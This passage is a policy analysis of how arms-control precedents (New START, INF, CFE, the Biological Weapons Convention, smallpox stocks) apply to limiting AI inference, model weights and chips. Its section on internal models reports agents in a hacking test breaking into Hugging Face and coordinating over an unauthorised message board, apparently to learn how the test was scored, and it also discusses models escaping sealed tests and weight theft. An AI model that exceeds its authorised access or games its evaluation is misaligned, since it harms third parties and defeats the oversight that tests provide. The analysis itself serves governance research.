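Governments could also cap the amount of inference, whatever its purpose. The closest precedent in arms control is New START, a treaty in force from 2011 to 2026. It limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia kept ready for use, but not the warheads they kept in storage. A similar AI agreement might cap the models that companies run for outside customers (served models) but not those that only the developer runs (internal models).

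### Three limits and eighteen inspections

Both countries can deliver nuclear warheads with land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Article II of the *New START Treaty* gave each country the same limits from February 2018:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that a missile takes off from. A missile counted as deployed only while it was in a launcher. When the US Navy took the missiles out of a submarine for a long overhaul, they and their warheads no longer counted, but the empty tubes still counted towards the limit of 800.

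Under New START, the parties counted the warheads that each missile actually carried. The 1991 START treaty, which New START replaced, had instead assigned the same number to every missile of a given type, usually the most that type had carried in tests. According to Pifer (2010), in *New START*, the older rule credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads in July 2009, when it had deployed about 2,200.

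A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Each country therefore gave the other a database of its weapons and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be at missile, submarine and bomber bases. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the hosts handed over a list of the warheads on every missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The other eight were for places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites.

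Checking one missile at a time was more effective than it sounds. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on one missile in ten. A single random check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten checks would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent.

After two years of such checks, the probability would be 88 per cent.

The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none, and the negotiators settled on one as an arbitrary figure. The rule also suited the United States, which had long wanted arms treaties to treat bombers leniently because they are slower than missiles and their crews can turn back.

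### A legal arsenal with most of its warheads in storage

The American arsenal shows how much the treaty left out. The table applies the treaty's counting rules to estimates from Knox (2026), *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

| Force | Deployed missiles or bombers | Warheads counted | Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | Warheads available | Time to load the rest |
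|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 43 | 43 | 300 | 780 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 220 | 970 | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| Total | 663 | 1,413 | 1,670 | 3,500 | |

This force complied with every limit. It had 663 deployed missiles and bombers, under the limit of 700. Including those not deployed, it had about 790 launchers and bombers, not counting a few used for tests, and the limit was 800. It had 1,413 warheads by the treaty's counting rules, under the limit of 1,550. But the whole American stockpile contains about 3,700 warheads, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). The treaty's limits therefore did not cover about 2,290 of them, including some 1,930 in reserve.

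The bombers are the quickest to load. Within weeks, the US Air Force could drive enough weapons from a depot in New Mexico to raise the number at the bomber bases from 300 to 780. It could have done this without breaking the treaty, which would still have counted each of the 43 bombers as one warhead. The submarines would take on more warheads as they returned to port. Loading the land-based missiles would take years because the air force is short of facilities and trained staff.

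Within about six months the United States could therefore go from 1,670 warheads to 3,100. In 2010 Pifer, a former American diplomat, expected that the country could deploy "perhaps more than 3,000" within months. By Knox's figures, Russia could add about 1,100 warheads to the 1,718 it has deployed, though some analysts suspect it could add thousands.

### Why the negotiators left storage out

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev limited the treaty talks to "strategic offensive arms" in a joint statement in April 2009. The Congressional Research Service interprets this wording as excluding stored warheads, as well as missile defences and shorter-range nuclear weapons.

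The United States valued its stored warheads as insurance. It could load them if one type of warhead turned out to be faulty or if relations with Russia broke down. Pifer adds that they gave it a way to respond if Russia cheated. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that thought New START restricted the United States too much, points out that the earlier 2002 Moscow Treaty set no limit on missiles and bombers so that the United States could respond quickly if conditions worsened.

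Stored warheads would also have been much harder to count. A warhead is small enough to hide in almost any bunker. Inspectors would have had to enter the most secret weapon depots and tell real warheads from dummies without learning how the real ones worked.

The negotiators limited the launchers instead, capping them at 800. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains that the cap was meant to prevent breakout, since a country with many empty launchers could quickly fill them. The treaty set no maximum for spare missiles, but each had a serial number and a declared location, and its owner had to report when it moved. The parties also banned systems for reloading launchers rapidly.

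These rules made stored warheads less useful, but they left plenty of room on the missiles for more warheads. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads each and can take eight.

### Destroying a whole class

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether deployed or in storage and whatever warhead they carried. It also banned both countries from producing or flight-testing new ones. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

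To enforce the ban on production, inspectors had to watch factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived next to the plant and monitored its gate around the clock. They could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray missile containers to check their contents. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in a similar way.

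START continued the monitoring at Votkinsk because mobile missiles are hard to count once they leave the factory. New START dropped the resident inspectors and instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, so that American satellites could follow it. Baker draws a lesson for AI from the fact that the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake.

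The INF Treaty also had gaps. It let the owners remove the nuclear warheads from missiles before destroying them, and it did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States left the treaty. Sixteen days later it test-fired a version of a naval cruise missile from the ground. It could do this quickly because the naval missile had always been legal, but it had no stock of the banned missiles to bring back.

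### Tanks in storage

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, counted stored weapons as well as deployed ones. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each, of which no more than 16,500 could be with active units. The rest had to stay at declared storage sites. The treaty set similar pairs of limits for artillery and armoured vehicles, so it combined a limit on holdings with a lower limit on deployment. Inspectors could check both because tanks are large and look much the same in a depot as in a barracks.

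The weak point of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was that its limits applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, many of a kind it would otherwise have had to destroy. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their own participation.

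### The end of New START

New START weakened in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine but promised to stay within the limits. The US State Department later had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

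The two sides then reportedly agreed informally to keep within the old limits for six months while they talked. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, point out that this understanding had no inspections or agreed definitions, so each government could decide for itself what counted as deployed. The US Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

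New START's expiry in 2026 mattered much sooner than the expiry of the naval treaties had. No country had spare battleships in storage in 1937, but in 2026 the extra warheads already existed, and the first of them could be loaded onto bombers within weeks.

The two countries also lost a source of information about each other. They had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the life of the treaty (Connecticut Public, 2026), or between four and five a day. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, an annual survey of nuclear arsenals, that the public figures from treaty declarations have also ended. They found that the United States had not loaded its reserve warheads by the end of 2025.

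On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. Trump's declared aim was denuclearisation. The leaders issued a short "Declaration toward Peace", which repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the declaration contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations. The three governments promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

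China has refused to negotiate reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts all warheads or only deployed ones. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has about 620 warheads but has deployed no more than 34, because it stores most of them away from its missiles. The United States therefore has about six times as many warheads as China in its stockpile, but more than fifty times as many deployed. A limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would not restrict China for years, since it could deploy all its warheads and still be 930 below the limit. A limit on stockpiles would affect all three countries more directly, but it would require inspecting storage sites, which New START avoided.

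### An internal model is not in storage

An AI agreement modelled on New START would treat served models as deployed warheads, internal models as stored ones, and chips as launchers. The comparison between chips and launchers works fairly well, because weights on a disk do nothing without chips to run them, just as a warhead in a bunker does nothing without a missile.

An internal model, however, is usually running. Its developer can use it at full strength to do research, write software or attack computer networks, even with no outside customers. A limit on served models would not cover any of these uses, and three cases from 2026 show how much it would miss.

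From 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring software worked.

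A cap on served models would have counted none of these agents, because no customer was using them. A cap on total inference would not have helped much either, because 1,200 agents are only about 1 per cent of the copies the example cluster could run.

The parties could cover this case by defining deployment physically, as New START did when it counted any missile in a launcher as deployed. They could count a model as deployed whenever it was connected to the outside world, even if no one was paying for it. Tests with internet access would then fall under the limit. But a model that escaped from a sealed test would put its developer in violation by accident, and the other parties might not learn of it until after the model had caused harm.

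A physical definition would also miss work that stays inside the company until it is finished. On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presented 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if some are wrong, the company produced and distributed a large body of research while the model remained internal.

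A developer under a cap on service could likewise sell what its model produces instead of access to the model. For example, it could use the model to design medicines and sell those. The agreement would then change the company's business without limiting what its model did. To count the products as well, the parties would have to trace which model had contributed to every drug, program or report.

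Anthropic's use of its own models raises a more serious problem. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is rough because Anthropic was assessing itself and used its own models to make the ratings. If it is even approximately right, internal inference is already helping to produce the next generation of models, whereas stored warheads never helped anyone design better ones.

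A cap on service could even speed this up. Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs and uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research. If an agreement halved its service, it could move 30,000 GPUs to research, increasing its research capacity by 75 per cent, to 70,000. It would also lose income, so it might not be able to afford to run them all for long. But a developer with rich investors or a government behind it could carry on, and rival states would worry most about those developers.

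Internal models can also enter service much faster than stored warheads. A developer that already runs a model for its own staff may only have to open it to customers, which might take hours, compared with weeks for a bomber and six months for the submarine fleet. As with China's stored warheads, the choice of what to count would favour some countries over others. A cap on served models would most restrict a country whose companies sell AI to the whole world, and would have much less effect on one that used its best models mainly for the state.

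### The case for limiting service

Many effects of AI still depend on how many copies are running. One copy of a model can write a convincing fraudulent message, but a criminal needs a great deal of inference to hold long conversations with a million people. Employers cannot replace many workers with a model if little inference is available. A cap on inference would limit such effects whatever the model's abilities and give governments time to respond. It would do little against a harm that requires only one success, such as the design of a new pathogen.

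Serving a model to customers is also easier to observe than using it internally. A foreign government can open an account and test the model. Customers notice when a model changes, and the company has to advertise, set prices and send bills. All this would make it hard to serve a forbidden model to the public in secret, but it wouldn't reveal how much inference the company runs in total. To measure that, inspectors would need the company's records or some access to its chips.

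New START also suggests that states will accept a limit on deployment more readily than a ban. The United States could agree to 1,550 deployed warheads partly because it kept its other warheads as insurance. A government that feared a rival's AI might similarly agree to restrict the sale of its best models if it could keep them for emergencies. Such a limit would have some value, since New START did reduce the number of weapons ready for use. Pifer put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at 2,600 to 2,700 before the treaty. But a model kept as insurance is much more dangerous than a warhead kept for the same purpose, because its owner would have strong reason to keep using it.

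The treaties suggest several ways to tighten a limit on service. The parties should count computation rather than models. Otherwise they would repeat the rule on bombers, and a model with a hundred million users would count the same as one with a thousand. The parties could also require notice before a developer offers a new model to the public. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left Votkinsk, but foreign experts would need longer than that to assess a model, so a notice period of weeks would make more sense.

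They could also copy the CFE Treaty by limiting the total number of chips and setting a lower limit on chips in active use. The rest would sit powered off in declared depots, where inspectors could count them much as they once counted tanks. A chip without power really is in storage, unlike an internal model, which can still be used. Monitoring factory gates would also suit chips, because they have to leave a plant physically, whereas a finished model can leave its data centre through a cable.

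A rule as strict as the INF Treaty would forbid anyone from running a model above a certain level, even inside the company that made it. It would have covered the mathematical model if that level had been set low enough. It would also have prevented the company from testing the model for dangers, and inspectors would have had to see inside every large data centre.

The counting rule in the original START might be a better compromise. START counted every missile as carrying as many warheads as its type could hold, so inspectors had less need to look inside. An AI agreement could similarly count every data centre as running as many copies of a model as its chips allowed. The cluster in the earlier example would count as 116,000 copies whatever it was doing, so its owner would not have to reveal whether it was serving customers, doing research or training a new model.

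This rule would overstate how much AI was in service, just as START credited the United States with more than twice the warheads it had deployed. Companies that used their chips for weather forecasts would reasonably object. But the rule would cover internal models, so a developer could not avoid it by no longer serving customers. In effect, it would limit how many chips a country could have rather than how much AI it had in service.

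## What changes when the limited thing can be copied?

The treaties on tanks and missiles relied on simple physical facts. A missile is expensive to replace, exists in only one place at a time, can be fired only once, and slowly deteriorates in storage. Its owner can also destroy it in front of inspectors, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with their declared chemical weapons, and everyone can then agree that the country has one fewer.

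None of this holds for a model's weights, apart from the cost of the first copy. The owner can keep the file in a hundred places at once. Running the model doesn't use it up, and the file doesn't wear out.

### The price of a second copy

At two bytes per weight, the model in the earlier example takes up 200 gigabytes, and one with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. An owner who accepts some loss of quality can store each weight in half a byte and shrink either file to a quarter of its size.

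Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the example run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.4 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at an illustrative $2 an hour each would cost the developer about $5 million. Anyone with access to the finished file can copy it over a one-gigabit connection in 27 minutes, onto a drive that costs perhaps $100. Even with salaries, data and failed experiments left out of the cost of training, the first copy costs about 50,000 times as much as the second.

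A stolen missile is missing from its owner's inventory, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for developers to keep weights in an enclave whose hardware limits how fast any data can leave, so that stealing them takes too long to be practical even if nobody notices the theft.

A limit on outgoing data is easier to meet for an internal model than for one served to customers. If a developer wants the theft of the 200-gigabyte file to take at least a year, the enclave can send out only about 6,300 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token of English text, that is about 1,600 tokens a second, the output of 32 running copies. The example cluster at full capacity sends out 23 million bytes a second, and a thief who could hide the weights in that traffic would have all of them in under two and a half hours. The standard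 suggests ways to send out less, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers, but a company with millions of customers still has to send them text.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Inspectors could verify that a particular machine no longer holds a model. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a method that Perito and Tsudik introduced in 2010, in which the inspector sends the machine as much random data as its memory can hold. The machine then has to prove that it has stored all of the data, which leaves no room for anything else. This works only if the machine cannot reach outside storage during the test, because otherwise it could store the random data elsewhere and keep the weights. *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing* (2012) states this assumption explicitly for its own version.

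An engineer may have copied the weights to a drive the day before a machine was wiped, and examining the machine would not reveal it. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) states that because people can copy ordinary digital information, they cannot use it alone to prove that they have deleted a message. At best, according to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), the proof covers one copy. Both papers solve this with quantum states, which in general cannot be copied and are disturbed by measurement. This does not help with weights, because ordinary chips have to read them as ordinary numbers.

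The evidence would have to come from the file's history instead. A developer that had kept its weights behind a strict exit limit since the first day of training could show that there had not been enough time for a complete copy to leave over the network. It would still have to account for every drive carried out of the building. If many employees had been able to download the model, the other parties could rely only on records, interviews and informers.

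### Germs have no tonnage limit

Biological weapons raise a similar problem, because organisms copy themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies only on a purpose rule much like the general purpose criterion for chemicals. A member may keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, such as producing a vaccine. The convention has no schedules and no equivalent of the one-tonne cap on nerve agents.

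A cap on kilograms of bacteria would have done little to prevent an arsenal. If a bacterial culture doubles every hour and has enough food and space, a milligram becomes a tonne after 30 doublings, in little more than a day. A government could comply with almost any cap and have an arsenal two days later. It would need large fermenters, but companies use those to make vaccines and beer.

The convention set up no inspectorate to check members' purposes. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after it signed in 1972, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it hidden behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and no inspection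 followed despite foreign suspicions. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was ready to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. Inspectors who counted only stored agent would have missed much of the threat. The plant's equipment was better evidence of what it could do than its stocks were, just as a data centre is better evidence of what a country can do with AI than a model stored on a drive.

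### Two freezers

Smallpox is the closest states have come to limiting stocks of an organism. The virus infects only humans, so after the last natural case in 1977 it survived only in laboratories. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held it in 1975 and only two did by 1984, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta. The Russian stock is now at Vector, a laboratory in Siberia. A World Health Organization committee has reviewed research on both stocks since 1999, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*.

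The World Health Assembly set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the two remaining stocks of smallpox virus. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* recounts that the date passed and that the assembly put off the decision again in 2011. Both stocks still existed when *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) reviewed the subject.

Governments reduced the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus from 75 to two even though the virus can be copied, mostly because the other laboratories had little reason to keep it. Nobody can confirm that the true number is two, and Meyer and colleagues warn that secret stocks may exist. They also cite Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet bioweapons programme, who claimed that the programme eventually turned smallpox into a weapon. Little other information is available, but if he was right, one of the two authorised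 keepers was breaking the rules.

In 2018 a Canadian laboratory showed that a pox virus could be made without a sample. The researchers wanted to test horsepox, a relative of smallpox, as a vaccine, but the virus may be extinct and they could not obtain the only identified specimen. They recreated it from its published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered from a company (Noyce, Lederman and Evans, 2018, *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*). Meyer and colleagues report that the work cost about $100,000 and took six months, most of it spent waiting for the DNA. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

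Researchers had published the sequences of dozens of smallpox samples in 2006, so the information was already outside the two laboratories. Meyer and colleagues conclude that even destroying every stock, official or secret, could not rule out the virus's return. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* had argued earlier that this might make destroying the official stocks pointless as a safeguard, but favoured it anyway, because any new case would have to be deliberate if no legitimate stock existed. The same reasoning gives some value to an AI deletion that nobody can verify, because once every party has declared that it no longer has a model, any running copy proves that someone lied or stole it.

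Controls on dangerous viruses have started to shift from the laboratories that hold them to the companies that make DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how slowly this has happened. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined smallpox as anything with more than 85 per cent of the virus's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the vaccine. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house. Many suppliers now check orders for dangerous sequences, but no general American law requires it. A rule that federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that screen was due to take effect in April 2025, but a new executive order soon afterwards left its future uncertain.

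Companies that make DNA play much the same role in biology as data centres do in AI, because both can turn a public file into something that works. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, which weakens control over the companies just as powerful home computers would weaken control over data centres. The main difference is that recreating a virus still takes skilled laboratory work, whereas people can run released model weights with standard software.

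### Designs without material

Governments have tried to keep weapon designs secret too. Hatz reviews research on the early nuclear years, when the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues not to publish work on fission, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later got past the Manhattan Project's security.

Those leaks contributed less to the spread of nuclear weapons than one might expect. Sastry and colleagues cite historical studies which found that access to design information is often not enough to produce a bomb. A country with a stolen design still has to enrich uranium, whereas someone with stolen weights doesn't have to train the model, because the weights are the result of training. Sastry and colleagues write that moderate expertise in machine learning is then enough to bypass the computation that was supposed to keep others out.

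In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export rules, added "intrusion software" to its control list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this the closest precedent for joint export controls on a category of software. Such controls can stop a company from selling a program abroad, but they cannot retrieve a file that is already public, and the Arrangement exempts software in the public domain.

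### Stopping before the first copy

If a limit on holdings cannot work, a limit on creation has to take effect before the first copy exists. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) add that limits on training matter less once dangerous models exist, and that control could become impossible if the weights spread.

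The biological cases support this only in part. Smallpox was once held in 75 laboratories and was later confined to two. A model is beyond recall once its developer publishes it or a thief copies it, which may happen long after training, or never. A ban on releasing weights could therefore come after training, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to one. But guards would have to prevent every theft, since one is enough to put the model beyond recall. Smallpox is also easier to lock away than a model that its owner wants to use, because nobody loses income when the virus stays in a freezer.

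An early limit also means giving up many harmless models to avoid a dangerous one. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so Scher and colleagues put their cap well below the level at which they expect danger. Between 50 and 100 models were already above it in mid-2025. Governments will find a cap this low hard to justify to voters until something has gone wrong.

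### Sixteen chips

Others might answer that a model file does nothing without chips to run it, so governments needn't count files if they can count chips. Sastry and colleagues emphasise that a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer far more easily than anyone can withhold a published model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a violator using AI systems to do forbidden research would usually need both a capable model and unmonitored chips.

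The protection this gives depends on how many chips are needed to run a model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, six times what the example model's weights need. For that model, the table uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s take a week to perform 10²² FLOP.

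| Task | Example cluster | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 90 days | 17 years |
| Run it, as efficiently as in training | 116,000 copies | 1,650 copies |
| Run it, at a quarter of that efficiency | 29,000 copies | 410 copies |

The chip limit is very effective against training but much less so against inference. Nobody would wait 17 years to train a model, but a criminal group or a small intelligence service could do a great deal with 400 copies of one. A larger organisation could spend about $35 million on seventy unconnected groups of 16 chips, each in its own building, and run as many copies as the whole cluster. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Under the draft, governments should watch for people who collect chips in this way, but inspectors would be looking for seventy ordinary rooms instead of one very large building.

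Many of the models above the proposed cap have openly released weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them and propose limiting their further training to 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in ten weeks. For the example model, the limit allows post-training on about 167 billion tokens, slightly more than the text in the earlier calculation about Alibaba. It would prevent large upgrades but still allow a good deal of fine-tuning.

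Developers of open models are also close behind the leaders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the gap at perhaps several months. If the gap stays this small, an agreement that left model release unrestricted would keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for less than a year.

The chip limit weakens further as the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance had been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Prices also reflect profit margins and newer chips, so the computation needed must have fallen more slowly. If it falls only threefold a year, then after four years one unmonitored group of 16 chips could do the work that now takes the example cluster, using a smaller model that answers equally well. A cap on training would not necessarily prevent this,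 since developers can distil such models from larger ones with little computation.

Chip limits are therefore a reasonable substitute for stock limits where the danger comes from millions of copies, as long as governments keep lowering the number of chips that anyone may own unmonitored. If a few hundred copies of a model are enough to be dangerous, chip limits are a poor substitute, and only a limit on creating the model, or very good security from the first day, would help.

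Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers unmonitored, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. They judge that there are no working prototypes of tools for monitoring these computers, or of models that run only on approved chips. Developers also could not add that restriction to copies people have already downloaded.

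## Can inspectors enforce different rules for training and inference on the same chips?

A rule that permits inference but limits training works only if inspectors can tell which of the two a group of chips is doing. To find out, they need some access to the data centre, which may also expose trade secrets or military work. Negotiators have faced both problems in weapons agreements, and researchers have proposed two theories of arms control to explain when they overcame them.

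### Enough information, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, so rival states should often gain by agreeing on limits, yet they seldom do. A state could ease its rival's fear of secret cheating by allowing inspections, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the rival may then learn too much. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces.

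They express the first condition as an inequality. Without a factor that discounts future gains, it says that an agreement can deter cheating only if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k, where

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period;
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- S is what the agreement is worth to both sides together, compared with losing it;
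- G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one who gets caught;
- k is the cost of arming.

For illustration, take S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. Monitors must then detect at least 33 per cent of attempts if secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and 88 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. A training run takes months, whereas a battleship took years to build, so secret training would be more likely to succeed in each period and monitors of AI would have to be very reliable.

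Intelligence services can sometimes monitor compliance well enough without inspections. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the major powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Spies could watch a shipyard, but they could not tell how many civilian aircraft factories would switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have helped, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them, partly to hide that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

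The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for narrower checks, such as monitoring the factory gate at Votkinsk.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials feared inspections for these reasons. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

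The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this dilemma, but nobody can test that claim. They also rely on the British navy's confidence in 1932 that it would easily detect a warship far over its tonnage limit. But a few years later, foreign governments could not establish the size of the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old limit.

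### Telling permitted from forbidden

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask why some technologies make this dilemma worse than others. They consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. They also consider integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn about much else.

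| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They judge that 23 cases strongly support the theory, but some of that support is weak. For example, motor vehicles count as a success because no treaty limits them, even though Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt to negotiate one.

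Their history of rockets is more persuasive because space rockets and missiles went from hard to easy to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites, while missiles stood in underground silos, so American negotiators no longer needed inspections to distinguish them. With satellites, peaceful and hostile uses became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

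### Where a data centre belongs

A data centre that runs and trains models on the same chips seems to fall in the dead zone, because training and inference look alike from outside and the owner can switch between them within a day. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies both theories to AI and is somewhat more hopeful. A large cluster is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and chips from a few suppliers, which helps inspectors. But the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so inspectors checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its research.

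Negotiators do have one advantage, because a limit on training only has to distinguish between two kinds of computation, whoever benefits from them. Vaynman and Volpe's categories separate military from civilian use, which is very hard to do for a general-purpose model. The history of rockets also suggests that a distinction can become clearer when engineers build for different purposes. Hatz cites work by Hickey that recommends designing permitted and restricted AI systems so that outsiders can tell them apart.

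### What the chips do differently

Training and inference differ most in how much the chips have to communicate. In a large cluster, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. During training, each group works on different text and calculates a correction for each weight, then the groups combine their corrections. For the example model with 100 billion weights, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per correction. If the cluster processes 4 million tokens between updates, the groups have to combine their corrections about every two seconds. During inference, each group can answer its own users without exchanging anything with the others. Only text has to go in and out of each group, at about four bytes a token.

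Training and inference also use memory differently. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because it stores the weight at two levels of precision, its latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. The example model would need 1.6 terabytes for this, compared with 200 gigabytes for the weights alone. But a chip that serves many users also stores intermediate results for each conversation, which can fill the remaining memory. Inspectors would therefore learn little from how full the memory is, and much more from its contents.

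Since only training changes the weights, a device that computed their fingerprint every hour could detect it without revealing the weights to anyone.

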